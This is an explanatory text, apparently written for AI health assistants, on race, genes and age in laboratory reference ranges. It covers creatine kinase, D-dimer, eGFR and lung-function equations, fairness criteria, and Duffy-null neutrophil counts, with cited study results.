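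The difference between the groups is too large to be chance, but the limit was probably too low for both. If it had suited the white workers, fewer than one in 30 should have been above it, and the probability of four or more would be under 1%. Exercise raises creatine kinase, and people at work may be more active than the people whose blood was used to set the original range. A separate range for Black patients would have corrected the larger error but not the smaller one among white patients.

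The previous section's advice was to ask about the underlying factor instead of race where possible, but an assistant has no simple substitute for race with creatine kinase yet. The study found no correlation between creatine kinase and lean body mass, the obvious candidate, though with only 60 people it could have missed a weak one. If someone reports a creatine kinase of 300, the assistant can first ask whether they have exercised hard in the past few days. It can then say that many healthy Black people have results above the usual limit, without asking the user's race. Muscle weakness or dark urine would call for medical attention whatever the range.

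Lahti's later paper, *Are the common reference intervals truly common* (2004), compared the Harris–Boyd test with the direct count on data from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, to see whether each country needed its own range for three enzymes, including creatine kinase. The two methods gave opposite answers for all three, and Lahti reports that some of these were not borderline cases. This leaves some doubt about the statistics for smaller differences between populations, though not for a gap as wide as 17 against four.

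### Race across many tests

Most differences between racial groups are smaller than the one in creatine kinase. Rappoport and colleagues used electronic health records to pick out healthy patients, compared the distributions of their results by race, and found differences in more than half of 50 common tests. In samples as large as hospital records provide, small differences can easily be statistically significant, so this finding alone doesn't justify splitting most ranges by race, though it is sometimes read that way. Justifying a split also requires knowing what share of each group falls outside the shared limits and whether those people are well.

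The categories are also a problem. People chose their own race or ethnicity from the hospital's list, which may put families from Lagos, Kingston and Chicago in one group. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Reference Intervals*, advises laboratories to divide their data by sex and race, "usually Caucasian and Black", and suggests that 30 to 40 people in each group are enough to test for a difference. It then raises the question of whether the difference is clinically significant. But a patient with Korean or mixed ancestry fits neither racial category, and 30 people are far too few to estimate a reference limit.

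The study is better evidence against trusting a common range near its edges. If an assistant knows that a test's results vary between populations, and a person's result is just outside the limit, it can mention that variation as one possible explanation. A significant difference between populations isn't enough to justify telling the person that the result is normal.

### D-dimer, where researchers followed the patients

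All of these rules measure how well a range fits healthy people. They don't show whether patients do better when doctors use separate limits, though researchers have checked this for one common test.

D-dimer is a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down a blood clot. When a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) seems possible but not very likely, a doctor can rule it out without a scan if the patient's D-dimer is below 500 µg/L. But D-dimer rises with age, so most older people are above 500 whether or not they have a clot. For patients over 50, the age-adjusted rule sets the cut-off at the patient's age multiplied by 10, which is 780 µg/L for a 78-year-old.

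Righini and colleagues tested the rule in the ADJUST-PE study, published in 2014. It included 3,346 emergency patients with a suspected embolism at 19 hospitals in Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Doctors first used a scoring system to judge how likely an embolism was. If the probability was not high and the D-dimer was below the age-adjusted cut-off, they did not scan the patient or treat them for a clot. The researchers followed these patients for three months.

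The most important patients were the 337 whose D-dimer was above 500 but below their own cut-off, since the old rule would have sent them for a scan. Of the 331 in the final analysis, one turned out to have a clot, a miss rate of 0.3% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.7%). Among patients aged 75 or older whose probability of a clot was not high, the share who could avoid a scan rose from 6.4% to 29.7%.

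The study had no comparison group managed under the old rule, and because it recorded only one missed clot, the true rate of missed clots could be several times higher than the observed rate. Even so, this is much better evidence than a percentile. D-dimer's cut-off is a decision limit, and the researchers raised it for older people only after checking what happened to those the higher cut-off newly classified as negative. The formula also avoids a jump between age groups, because it gives 500 at age 50 and rises by 10 a year.

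An assistant that asks for the user's age and does the multiplication could still get the answer badly wrong. The rule applies only after a clinician has judged that an embolism is not very likely, and someone typing in a result at home may not have had that assessment. Laboratories also report D-dimer in two kinds of unit, one of which gives numbers about half as large. For a 78-year-old, a result of 700 is below the cut-off in the units the study used, but 700 in the other units is equivalent to about 1,400, and the patient needs a scan.

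## What happened when race was removed from kidney and lung equations

The age-adjusted D-dimer rule rests on a study that followed the patients it affected, but kidney and lung specialists adopted race adjustments without such a study. A race adjustment is a term in an equation or a separate range that changes how a result is interpreted based on the patient's recorded race. These adjustments came from differences between group averages. Medical societies withdrew them between 2021 and 2023, and researchers have since measured some of the consequences.

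### Estimating kidney function from creatinine

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. It is measured in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface, but the figures below omit the unit. Doctors can measure GFR by injecting a substance that the kidneys remove and tracking how fast it disappears, but *GFR Equations* (Merchant, Gadegbeku and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method as costly, slow and often limited to research.

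Laboratories usually estimate the filtration rate from creatinine in the blood instead. If filtration halves, blood creatinine roughly doubles. But the level also depends on how much creatinine the body makes, which varies with muscle, diet and exercise. The equations use age and sex to account for some of that variation, and the result is called the estimated GFR, or eGFR.

In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other people with the same measured GFR. The equations therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by a fixed number, about 1.21 in a 1999 equation and 1.159 in its 2009 successor. Muscle, which many doctors assumed was the reason, doesn't fully explain the difference. Merchant and colleagues cite a study by Hsu and colleagues in which Black patients' creatinine was still 8.7% higher after the researchers allowed for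 height, weight and fat-free mass. Nobody has fully identified the other causes.

### One patient under three equations

For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

There are two ways to take race out of it. A laboratory can delete the multiplier and leave everything else alone, which gives Black patients the estimate that everyone else already had. Or researchers can fit the equation again to the original data without telling it anyone's race, which moves all the other numbers slightly. The group that produced the 2009 equation did this in 2021:

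eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

About a third of the people in the original data were Black, so the refitted equation gives estimates between the two old ones. The table shows the results for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL.

| Equation | If he is Black | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 67 | 58 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 58 | 58 |
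| 2021 | 61 | 61 |

An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months is enough to diagnose chronic kidney disease. This decision limit is the same for everybody. Under the old equation, only the white man qualified for the diagnosis. Both men would qualify if the multiplier were deleted, but neither does under the 2021 equation. At a slightly higher creatinine of 1.5, the 2021 equation lowers the Black man's estimate from 62 to 56, so he would now qualify.

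### Deleting the multiplier

Some American hospitals removed the race multiplier before the 2021 equation existed. Duggal, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *National Estimates of CKD Prevalence*, calculated what would happen if everyone did. The share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease would rise from 5.2% to 10.6% in a national health survey, and from 12.4% to 21.6% among Black patients of the Veterans Affairs health system. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* reports a similar national rise, from 5.8% to 10.4%, or about 980,000 more people.

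Duggal's team also looked at medicines that doctors reduce or stop when the kidneys are weak. Without the multiplier, many Black veterans would fall to an eGFR at which the guidance calls for a change:

| Medicine | Share of Black users whose dose would need review |
|---|---|
| Gabapentin (nerve pain) | 41.0% |
| Ciprofloxacin (infections) | 33.5% |
| Metformin (diabetes) | 24.0% |
| Atenolol (blood pressure) | 6.9% |
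| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 6.6% |
| Tramadol (pain) | 5.8% |

These patients have been taking too much if the lower estimates are right, but otherwise doctors would be cutting doses that patients need. The developers compared the equations' estimates with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. For the typical Black participant, removing the multiplier from the 2009 equation changed an overestimate of 3.7 into an underestimate of 7.1.

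Duggal and colleagues did find one advantage to removing the race adjustment. Without it, an equation that predicts who will progress to kidney failure was slightly better calibrated for Black adults, mainly those at higher risk.

### The 2021 equation and cystatin C

The same comparison with measured GFR shows how the 2021 equation shifted the errors between groups.

| Equation | Typical error, Black participants | Typical error, other participants |
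|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 creatinine, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2012 cystatin C | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

The 2021 creatinine equation's error for Black participants is almost the same size as the old equation's, but in the opposite direction. Everyone else's estimates became less accurate, and the gap between the two groups' errors more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.6. In a separate set of nearly 34,000 patients with measured GFR, the 2021 equation was almost exactly right for non-Black patients and about 6 too low for Black patients. The group with the larger error differs between the two datasets, but the gap widened in both.

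An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis, a referral or a place on the transplant list. According to Merchant and colleagues, an estimate that is too low can lead to weaker doses of chemotherapy or antibiotics, exclusion from clinical trials, and refusal as a kidney donor or as a candidate for a heart or lung transplant. They also report seeing patients made anxious by a new diagnosis. In a study they cite, advice about cancer drugs would have differed for 18% of Black patients depending on whether the equation included race.

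These group errors are small compared with the uncertainty for any one person. About 87% of estimates from the 2021 creatinine equation are within 30% of the measured value, so a patient with an eGFR of 50 could easily have a true rate from 35 to 65. But a shift of 4 matters across a population, because it moves everyone near a decision limit in the same direction. The developers projected that the share of Black American adults with an eGFR below 60 would rise from 6.5% to 8.6%, about half the increase that deletion would cause. Among other adults, the share would fall from 6.9% to 5.3%.

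Measuring a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the problem. Almost all cells make this small protein at a fairly steady rate, and the kidneys filter it. An equation based on cystatin C alone has almost no typical error in either group and has never included race. Combining cystatin C with creatinine gives more precise estimates for individuals, with about 91% within 30% of the measured value in both groups. However, smoking, inflammation, body size and thyroid disease can distort cystatin C results. According to Merchant and colleagues, cost, poor availability and lack of insurance cover have limited its use.

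If a creatinine-based eGFR is close to a decision limit, an assistant can suggest asking the doctor about a cystatin C test, which would give the patient more information than any question about race.

### Referrals and complications

In *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024) used the records of 547,194 adults to study what doctors did after Stanford Health Care switched to the 2021 equation in December 2021. The new equation lowered Black patients' estimates by 10% on average and moved 18% of their results to a more severe stage of kidney disease. It raised other patients' estimates by 5%.

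The researchers extended the earlier trend in referrals to kidney specialists and compared it with referrals after the equation changed. They expected 38 referrals per quarter for every 10,000 Black patients under the old equation, and estimated 34 under the new one. Visits to specialists were also close to the expected number, at 188 compared with 189.

Cusick and colleagues suggest several reasons. Doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure when deciding whom to refer. Most changes in stage were between the two mildest, where a referral is unlikely either way. Only 5% of the patients were Black, and the results are compatible with anything from a 43% fall in their referrals to a 23% rise. The clinics were also under strain, as the median wait for an appointment grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023. The study makes a large effect at Stanford unlikely, but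 it could have missed a modest one.

A larger study, *Time to Hyperkalemia and Other Outcomes* (Baker, Goodwin Cartwright and colleagues, 2024), had seemingly more encouraging results. It compared 261,774 Americans first diagnosed with chronic kidney disease either in 2021, before most laboratories had switched, or in 2022. In the year after diagnosis, the 2022 group had a lower risk of all four bad outcomes: high potassium, a prescription for a potassium-lowering drug, a doubling of creatinine (26% lower), and surgery to prepare for dialysis.

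The new equation probably doesn't explain much of this, because both groups improved. The equation lowered Black patients' estimates and raised everyone else's, so any benefit from earlier diagnosis should have gone to Black patients, and other patients should have done slightly worse. The risk of high potassium fell by 17% in Black patients and by 22% in other patients, and for the other three outcomes the change did not differ by race. Something else that changed between 2021 and 2022, such as the pandemic or treatment, is a more likely cause.

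Earlier diagnosis can also make outcomes look better even if nobody's disease progresses more slowly, because people diagnosed at a milder stage are less likely to have complications in the following year. The potassium figures are also doubtful. Within a year, 54% of all patients were classed as having high potassium, which is so many that the definition may have included people with ordinary results.

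### Waiting time for a transplant

The clearest benefit to Black patients came from transplant policy. In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. For a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives a GFR of 21 and the 2021 equation gives 19. Under the 2009 equation, his waiting time would not have started until his kidney function got worse.

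In June 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant waiting list, banned equations that include race. The ban did not restore the waiting time that Black candidates had already lost. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) describes a second policy, in force since 5 January 2023, that requires hospitals to find those candidates and apply for the missing time.

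Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effect of the waiting time policy on 181,314 candidates. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 people had gained waiting time by June 2025, a median of 1.7 years each. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. If the number of kidneys had been fixed, other candidates would have received about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings. Their rate barely changed, so the supply of kidneys probably grew over the same period.

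One patient who benefited, a man named Craig, received a kidney a few days after learning that he would be credited with four years of waiting time, according to the American Kidney Fund, a patients' charity.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 gained waiting time, 104 could not prove their claim because they had no laboratory records old enough to show when their GFR had reached 20, and nine had died.

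After the initial rise, transplant rates gradually fell again in both groups. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, the American Kidney Fund's chief medical officer, said the policy had made up for a historical wrong. Garimella sees getting onto the waiting list as the remaining obstacle.

The contrast with Stanford probably comes from how each decision uses eGFR. Referral to a kidney specialist depends on many other things, while the transplant rules let patients start accruing waiting time once their eGFR falls to 20. An equation's effect on patients, good or bad, is greatest when a decision follows automatically from its result.

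### Comparing old and new reports

An assistant that compares a person's results over time can mistake a change of equation for a change in kidney function. If a Black man's creatinine stays at 1.4 mg/dL while his laboratory switches equations, his eGFR can drop from 67 to 61, and the assistant might tell him that he has lost kidney function. A white man with the same creatinine would go from 58 to 61 and appear to have recovered from chronic kidney disease.

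The assistant should instead compare the creatinine results or recalculate both estimates with the 2021 equation, which requires the person's age and sex but not their race. If it applied the old race multiplier, as some language models have done, its estimate could contradict the eGFR printed on a current American report.

### How lung tests use race

In spirometry, a person breathes in deeply and blows as hard as possible into a machine. One of the main results is FEV₁, the volume of air that comes out in the first second. Taller people have larger lungs, and lung function declines with age, so doctors compare the result with a prediction for a healthy person of the same height, age and sex. They express the difference as a z-score:

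z = (measured value − predicted value) ÷ standard deviation in healthy people

The usual lower limit is the 5th percentile, a z-score of about −1.64. It flags 5% of healthy people as low, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary lower reference limit.

The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations, GLI-2012, gave separate predictions for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people and an average for everyone else. They predicted lower values for Black people than for white people of the same height, age and sex. GLI-Global, published in 2022, uses the same data but weights the four groups equally and gives a single prediction regardless of race. The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society now recommend it for all patients.

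An invented case shows the effect. Suppose a Black woman blows 2.45 litres, and the standard deviation is 0.45 litres under every equation. (Real equations also correct for skewed distributions.)

| Prediction | Predicted FEV₁ | z-score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Black women | 3.00 | −1.2 | Normal |
| Averaged across groups | 3.25 | −1.8 | Low |
| For white women | 3.40 | −2.1 | Low |

A Black woman's lung function can be low by the averaged equation but normal by the equation for Black women. The low result is a false alarm if her lungs are healthy, but if pollution or a dangerous job has damaged them, the normal result misses the damage.

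### Who gains and who loses

In 2024, Diao and colleagues estimated the effects of moving the whole US from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global. Diagnoses of lung impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $500 million for white veterans. Eligibility for jobs that require a certain level of lung function would change for about 2.3 million people.

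A lower score therefore helps a Black veteran claiming compensation but hurts a Black applicant to the fire service. It can also count against a patient who needs part of a lung removed for cancer, since surgeons use the test to judge who can survive the operation.

Race adjustment has had this double effect for decades. Adibi and Sadatsafavi trace the idea of a racial "deficiency" in the lungs to Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery doctor on American plantations. In 1978, however, the US workplace safety agency required an adjustment for cotton workers so that employers could not use the test to turn away healthy Black applicants.

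### How much of the gap comes from harmful exposures

An adjustment for Black patients counts their lower average lung function as healthy, whereas a single white standard would count the whole difference as damage. The averaged equation, GLI-Global, falls in between. To work out where, Adibi and Sadatsafavi took the difference between each group's old prediction and its GLI-Global prediction, then divided it by the difference between the old prediction and the white one. In the invented case, this is (3.25 − 3.00) ÷ (3.40 − 3.00), or about 62%.

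The example's figures match their real result. Using data on 9,878 American adults, they found that using GLI-Global is equivalent to assuming that harmful social and environmental exposures cause 62% of the gap in FEV₁ between Black and white people, and 39% of the gap for Asian adults. These percentages are an unintended by-product of giving four groups equal weight, although the equation's developers describe it as making no assumption about exposures.

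Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues had earlier estimated that the true shares were much lower, at 26% for Black adults and 7% for Asian adults. If 26% is right, the predicted value for the woman in the example should be about 3.1 litres, and her z-score would be about −1.5, which is normal.

The 26% is uncertain because it includes only the exposures that a national survey recorded, and a survey of adults is unlikely to fully capture the air they breathed as children. The real share could be much higher, and the data don't rule out 62%. But choosing an equation means choosing a figure, and for patients near the lower limit, that figure determines whether their result is classed as normal.

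### Why predicting deaths does not validate a range

Kidney researchers can inject a marker, measure a patient's true GFR and see which equation comes closest. Lung researchers have no equivalent test, because a reference equation predicts what a patient's lungs would do if they were healthy, and nobody can observe that in a patient who may be ill.

Several teams have therefore tested the equations on later outcomes. Diao and colleagues found that GLI-2012 and GLI-Global predicted symptoms, hospital use and death about equally well. Others had found that race-specific equations were no better than averaged ones, and the two lung societies relied on such studies when they changed their advice.

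Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this method by including a plainly wrong equation that predicted the same FEV₁ for everybody, regardless of age, sex or height. They applied all three equations to Americans who were current or former smokers or had respiratory symptoms or disease. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve, which, like the concordance index in the NORMA study, is 0.5 for random guessing.

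| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |

The wrong equation predicted death far better than the other two, most likely because of age. Older people blow out less air and die sooner, and the wrong equation doesn't remove the effect of age from the score as a good reference equation does. In the same way, an equation that leaves out race can predict death more accurately because of other things that shorten Black Americans' lives, even things unrelated to their lungs.

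The D-dimer study avoided this problem because its researchers looked for clots, which the test is meant to detect, rather than deaths from any cause. A comparable lung study would follow people whose lung function is normal by one equation and low by the other, and see which of them developed lung disease or benefited from treatment.

### Why no score passes every fairness test

Researchers on algorithmic fairness use three main tests, and each expresses a reasonable idea of equal treatment. Independence requires a score to have the same distribution in every group. Separation requires equal error rates, so the score must miss the same share of ill people and wrongly flag the same share of healthy people in every group. Sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group.

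Independence and sufficiency conflict whenever the groups have different rates of the outcome. A group's death rate is the risk at each score, weighted by the share of the group with that score:

P(death | group) = Σ P(death | score) × P(score | group)

Sufficiency makes the first term on the right the same for every group, and independence does the same for the second. If both hold, every group must have the same death rate, so when the real death rates differ, at least one of the tests fails.

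Separation conflicts with sufficiency for a similar reason. Suppose a test flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 200 people are ill, so the test flags 160 ill people and 80 healthy people, and 67% of those flagged are ill. In the second group, 100 people are ill, so the test flags 80 ill people and 90 healthy people, and only 47% of those flagged are ill. The error rates are identical, but a flagged person is more likely to be ill in the first group. This difference would disappear only if the test were perfect or the groups had equal rates of illness.

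In spirometry, race-specific z-scores satisfy independence because each group is compared with itself. Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude from earlier studies that z-scores from averaged equations satisfy sufficiency, since Black and white people with the same lung volume had about the same risk of death. They consider sufficiency appropriate for clinical care, where a score should mean the same risk for every patient. In job screening, race-specific scores give applicants from each group the same chance of passing. One equation can't give both equal risk at each score and equal chances of passing. GLI-Global doesn't use race, but its z-scores are still lower on average for Black people.

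### The arguments for and against race adjustment

The best-known case against race adjustment is *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2020 article by Vyas and colleagues. They argued that race is a poor guide to a person's genes, that differences between groups can reflect the effects of racism, and that many adjustments steer care away from Black patients. They wanted anyone proposing an adjustment to show good evidence, a plausible cause for the difference, and the likely effect on inequality. The kidney multiplier did poorly on the second requirement because nobody could say what it measured.

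The economist Charles Manski and others defend using race where it improves predictions. They argue that doctors can always ignore extra information about a patient, so having it should leave patients at least as well off on average. Leaving out a useful predictor makes some decisions worse, possibly for the people the change was meant to help. Williams (2023) makes a similar argument about kidney equations in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. Williams writes that the original equation led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR, while the new one is projected to remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults.

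Manski's argument is stronger for kidneys than for lungs, because GFR is a physical quantity and the race multiplier brought the two groups' errors closer together. But the argument supports using race only until something better is available. Adding cystatin C to the old creatinine equation reduced the multiplier needed from 1.159 to 1.08, and the combined equation is nearly unbiased for Black patients even without a multiplier.

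Race helps predict how much air a person will blow out, but including it does not necessarily make a lung equation a better standard, because part of the difference it predicts may be damage. A race-specific range would then treat that damage as normal, the same fault a separate HbA1c range for smokers would have.

Medical societies have mostly sided with Vyas. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. By May 2026, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, societies had also removed race from equations for cardiovascular risk and for the chance of vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove race from their calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures. They judged that removing it would reduce accuracy too much and that the loss would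 be unfair to underserved patients, so both sides appeal to fairness.

An assistant can't settle this dispute in a chat, but it can disclose it. If someone's lung result is normal under one equation and low under the other, the assistant should name the equation the lab report used and say that the result would be classified differently under the other. Asking about symptoms, smoking and exposure at work is then more useful than asking about race.

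### Section 1557 and decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both equations and AI. From May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule did not ban race as an input.

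The US health department has since narrowed a related protection. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends the department's use of disparate impact, meaning a neutral policy's unequal effect on different groups, to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The rule did not repeal the Section 1557 provision on tools, but Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how strictly the department will now enforce that provision.

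The change may favour equations without race, even inaccurate ones. A race multiplier explicitly treats patients differently by race, so it can still be challenged as intentional discrimination. An equation that ignores race but underestimates Black patients' kidney function would be harder to challenge without disparate-impact claims. The 2024 rule applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, so it would cover an assistant that a hospital offers its patients, but probably not a general chatbot that people use on their own.

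## Ranges that should follow a gene: neutrophils and HbA1c

Nobody has fully explained why Black participants in the old kidney studies had higher creatinine, so doctors couldn't simply replace race in the equation with the cause of the difference. For two other blood tests, researchers have traced much of the difference between groups to particular genes. A variant in one gene gives many healthy people of African or Middle Eastern descent low counts of neutrophils, the white blood cells that attack bacteria. Variants in another gene make HbA1c, which is used to diagnose diabetes, read too low for a person's blood sugar. The usual limits don't account for these variants, so they can flag healthy people as having too few neutrophils and miss people who have diabetes.

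### The Duffy-null variant

Doctors usually diagnose neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells called neutrophils, when the count is below 1.5 × 10⁹ per litre of blood. Many healthy African Americans have white cell counts below the range for people of European descent. Researchers first narrowed the cause to a stretch of about 900,000 DNA letters on chromosome 1. *Reduced Neutrophil Count in People of African Descent* (2009) describes how they then used samples from 6,005 people to narrow it to a single letter.

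That letter is part of the switch for a gene called ACKR1. People who inherit the changed letter from both parents are Duffy-null, meaning their red blood cells lack the Duffy protein, a blood-group marker. In mice, red cells without this protein alter how the bone marrow makes neutrophils, and more neutrophils leave the blood and settle in the spleen. A blood test counts only the neutrophils in the blood, so the count can be low even if the body has a normal total.

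The variant partly protects people against *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite, and is common where that parasite has been common. *Multinational Assessment of Absolute Neutrophil Counts and White Blood Cell Counts* (Hibbs, Chipare and colleagues, 2025) gives rates of 80% to 100% in West Africa, more than half in parts of the Middle East, and under 1% among people of European, South Asian or East Asian ancestry. *Medical haematology trial eligibility and the Duffy null‐associated neutrophil count* (Tsiamita, Aiken and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 65% of Black Americans and 80% of Black people in Britain are Duffy-null.

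### Infection risk

A low neutrophil count matters because it usually means a higher risk of infection. *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* (Legge, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this is true of Duffy-null people in the UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British volunteers. Among Black participants, 18.7% of the 6,345 who were Duffy-null had a recorded infection, compared with 22.2% of the 1,281 who were not. Adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and ancestry, the rates were about the same (ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.13). A smaller Danish sample gave a similar result.

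The evidence is weaker for the lowest counts. Duffy-null people with counts between 1.0 and 1.5 had 17% more infections than Duffy-null people with normal counts, but with only 323 people in the group, the true figure could be anywhere from 8% fewer to 48% more. Among people without the variant, those with counts in the same range had 25% more infections, so the extra risk may be the same in both groups. Only 39 Duffy-null people had counts below 1.0, and the researchers had only one count per person, which may not have been taken near the time of an infection.

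The variant itself does not seem to make people more prone to infection, but it is less certain that a count of 1.1 is harmless in everyone with the variant.

### Ranges for Duffy-null people

Hibbs and colleagues measured neutrophils in healthy Duffy-null adults in four countries. *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* (Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2026) did the same with hospital records in Alabama.

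| Duffy-null adults | Their range | Local laboratory's lower limit | Share below the local limit | Share below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia (122) | 0.82–6.37 | 2.0 | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| Jazan, Saudi Arabia (169) | 1.14–5.29 | 2.5 | 50.9% | 9.5% |
| United Kingdom (488) | 1.19–5.46 | 2.0 | 26.0% | 8.4% |
| Boston (120) | 1.21–5.39 | 1.92 | 21.7% | 9.2% |
| Alabama (122) | 1.01–4.34 | 1.80 | over 75% | over 50% |

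The first four groups agree well and together give a lower limit of about 1.2. A Duffy-null person with a count of 1.3 is therefore within the range for Duffy-null people but neutropenic by the usual cut-off.

The Alabama figures are much lower, possibly because the study included only patients whose red cells had been typed. If doctors ordered the typing for some of them because their counts were low, the sample would contain too many low counts. The other four ranges are probably a better guide.

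### Trials, biopsies and clozapine

Trials of cancer drugs often admit only patients with a neutrophil count of at least 1.5. Hibbs, Aiken and colleagues (2024), in *Cancer Trial Eligibility and Therapy Modifications*, checked the entry rules of 289 phase 3 trials for five common cancers. In 77% of the trials, the rules could exclude a patient for a count within the Duffy-null range. Some rules set a number, and others used vaguer terms, such as "adequate hematologic function". The main reason for such rules is the risk of infection during chemotherapy, but half of the 24 trials that tested only hormone therapy also had one.

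The researchers also examined 71 drug regimens intended to cure these cancers. For 54% of them, the guidance was to delay, reduce or stop treatment at neutrophil counts that are normal for Duffy-null people. Patients who receive less chemotherapy than planned tend not to live as long.

These percentages describe the rules and don't measure how many patients were excluded. Only about one in ten Duffy-null people has a neutrophil count below 1.5 when healthy, so most would still qualify for a trial. But trials have long made exceptions for Gilbert syndrome, a harmless inherited condition that raises bilirubin. Hibbs and colleagues note that Gilbert syndrome affects about 10% of Americans, most of them white. They add that Duffy-null counts are about as common but rarely get an exception.

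The researchers suggest lowering the entry limit for Duffy-null patients by 40%, from 1.5 to 0.9, because their counts are about 40% lower on average. Changing the dosing rules would be riskier because chemotherapy destroys neutrophils, so the researchers want trials to establish how low a Duffy-null patient's count can safely fall before doctors reduce the dose.

Outside cancer, Tsiamita and colleagues found similar exclusions in 10% of 169 trials for blood disorders, including four of 21 trials for sickle cell disease. Many patients with sickle cell disease are Duffy-null.

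Some people have had bone marrow biopsies because of a harmlessly low neutrophil count. At one American medical centre, doctors did these biopsies for modest neutropenia more often on Black patients than on white ones, according to *Frequency of benign neutropenia among Black versus White individuals* (2022). A biopsy there cost about $6,000. Most blood banks can check a patient's Duffy type from a blood sample, according to *Management of Graves Disease With Co-Existing Duffy-Null Phenotype* (2025).

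In psychiatry, the usual neutrophil limit can force patients off a drug that works. Clozapine is the only drug licensed in Britain for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment. In about 0.4% of users it destroys nearly all the neutrophils, which can be fatal, so patients have regular blood tests and must stop taking it if their count falls below 1.5. The limit is 1.0 for people with a confirmed Duffy-null count, but confirmation can take years. *ACKR1/Duffy‐null genotype testing for clozapine* (Murtough, Stellakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an average delay of 8.8 years at one London service. It also cites a study in which 33% of Duffy-null users had a temporary neutropenia within six months, compared with 6% of other users. Patients who stop clozapine unnecessarily risk relapse, a stay in hospital and suicide.

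### Why race is a poor substitute for the test

If a laboratory gave all Black patients the Duffy-null range, it would be too low for those who are not Duffy-null, and Duffy-null patients who are not Black would miss out on it. In the Boston biobank that Hibbs and colleagues studied, 36% of the Black participants were not Duffy-null, and 17% of the Duffy-null participants did not identify as Black. Once the researchers knew someone's Duffy type, race added nothing. In the UK Biobank, Duffy-null people had neutrophil counts about 1.4 lower than everyone else, while Black and non-Black Duffy-null people differed by only 0.05, which could be chance.

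Race is a better guide to Duffy-null status when the neutrophil count is already low. Of the 306 Black participants in the UK Biobank with a count below 1.5, 303 were Duffy-null, so an assistant that guessed from race would have been right 99% of the time. But most of these volunteers were in reasonable health. Among patients, more low counts come from illness or medicines.

Saiz Sierra, Ferrando Núñez and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients*, show how much worse the guess can become. They tested 269 patients in Girona, Spain, who had neutrophil counts below 1.5 and whose background suggested the Duffy-null variant. Although doctors had already looked for obvious causes, 36 patients (13%) were not Duffy-null, and several of them turned out to have an autoimmune disease, an underactive thyroid, a viral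 infection or a reaction to a drug. The median count was about 1.1 in both groups, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

Birthplace was no better. All 71 patients from Gambia were Duffy-null, but so were 26 patients born in Spain, who made up 11% of the Duffy-null total and may be the children of African migrants. A doctor who asked only where they were born could have missed the explanation. The study probably understates this problem because it did not test patients whose background didn't suggest the variant.

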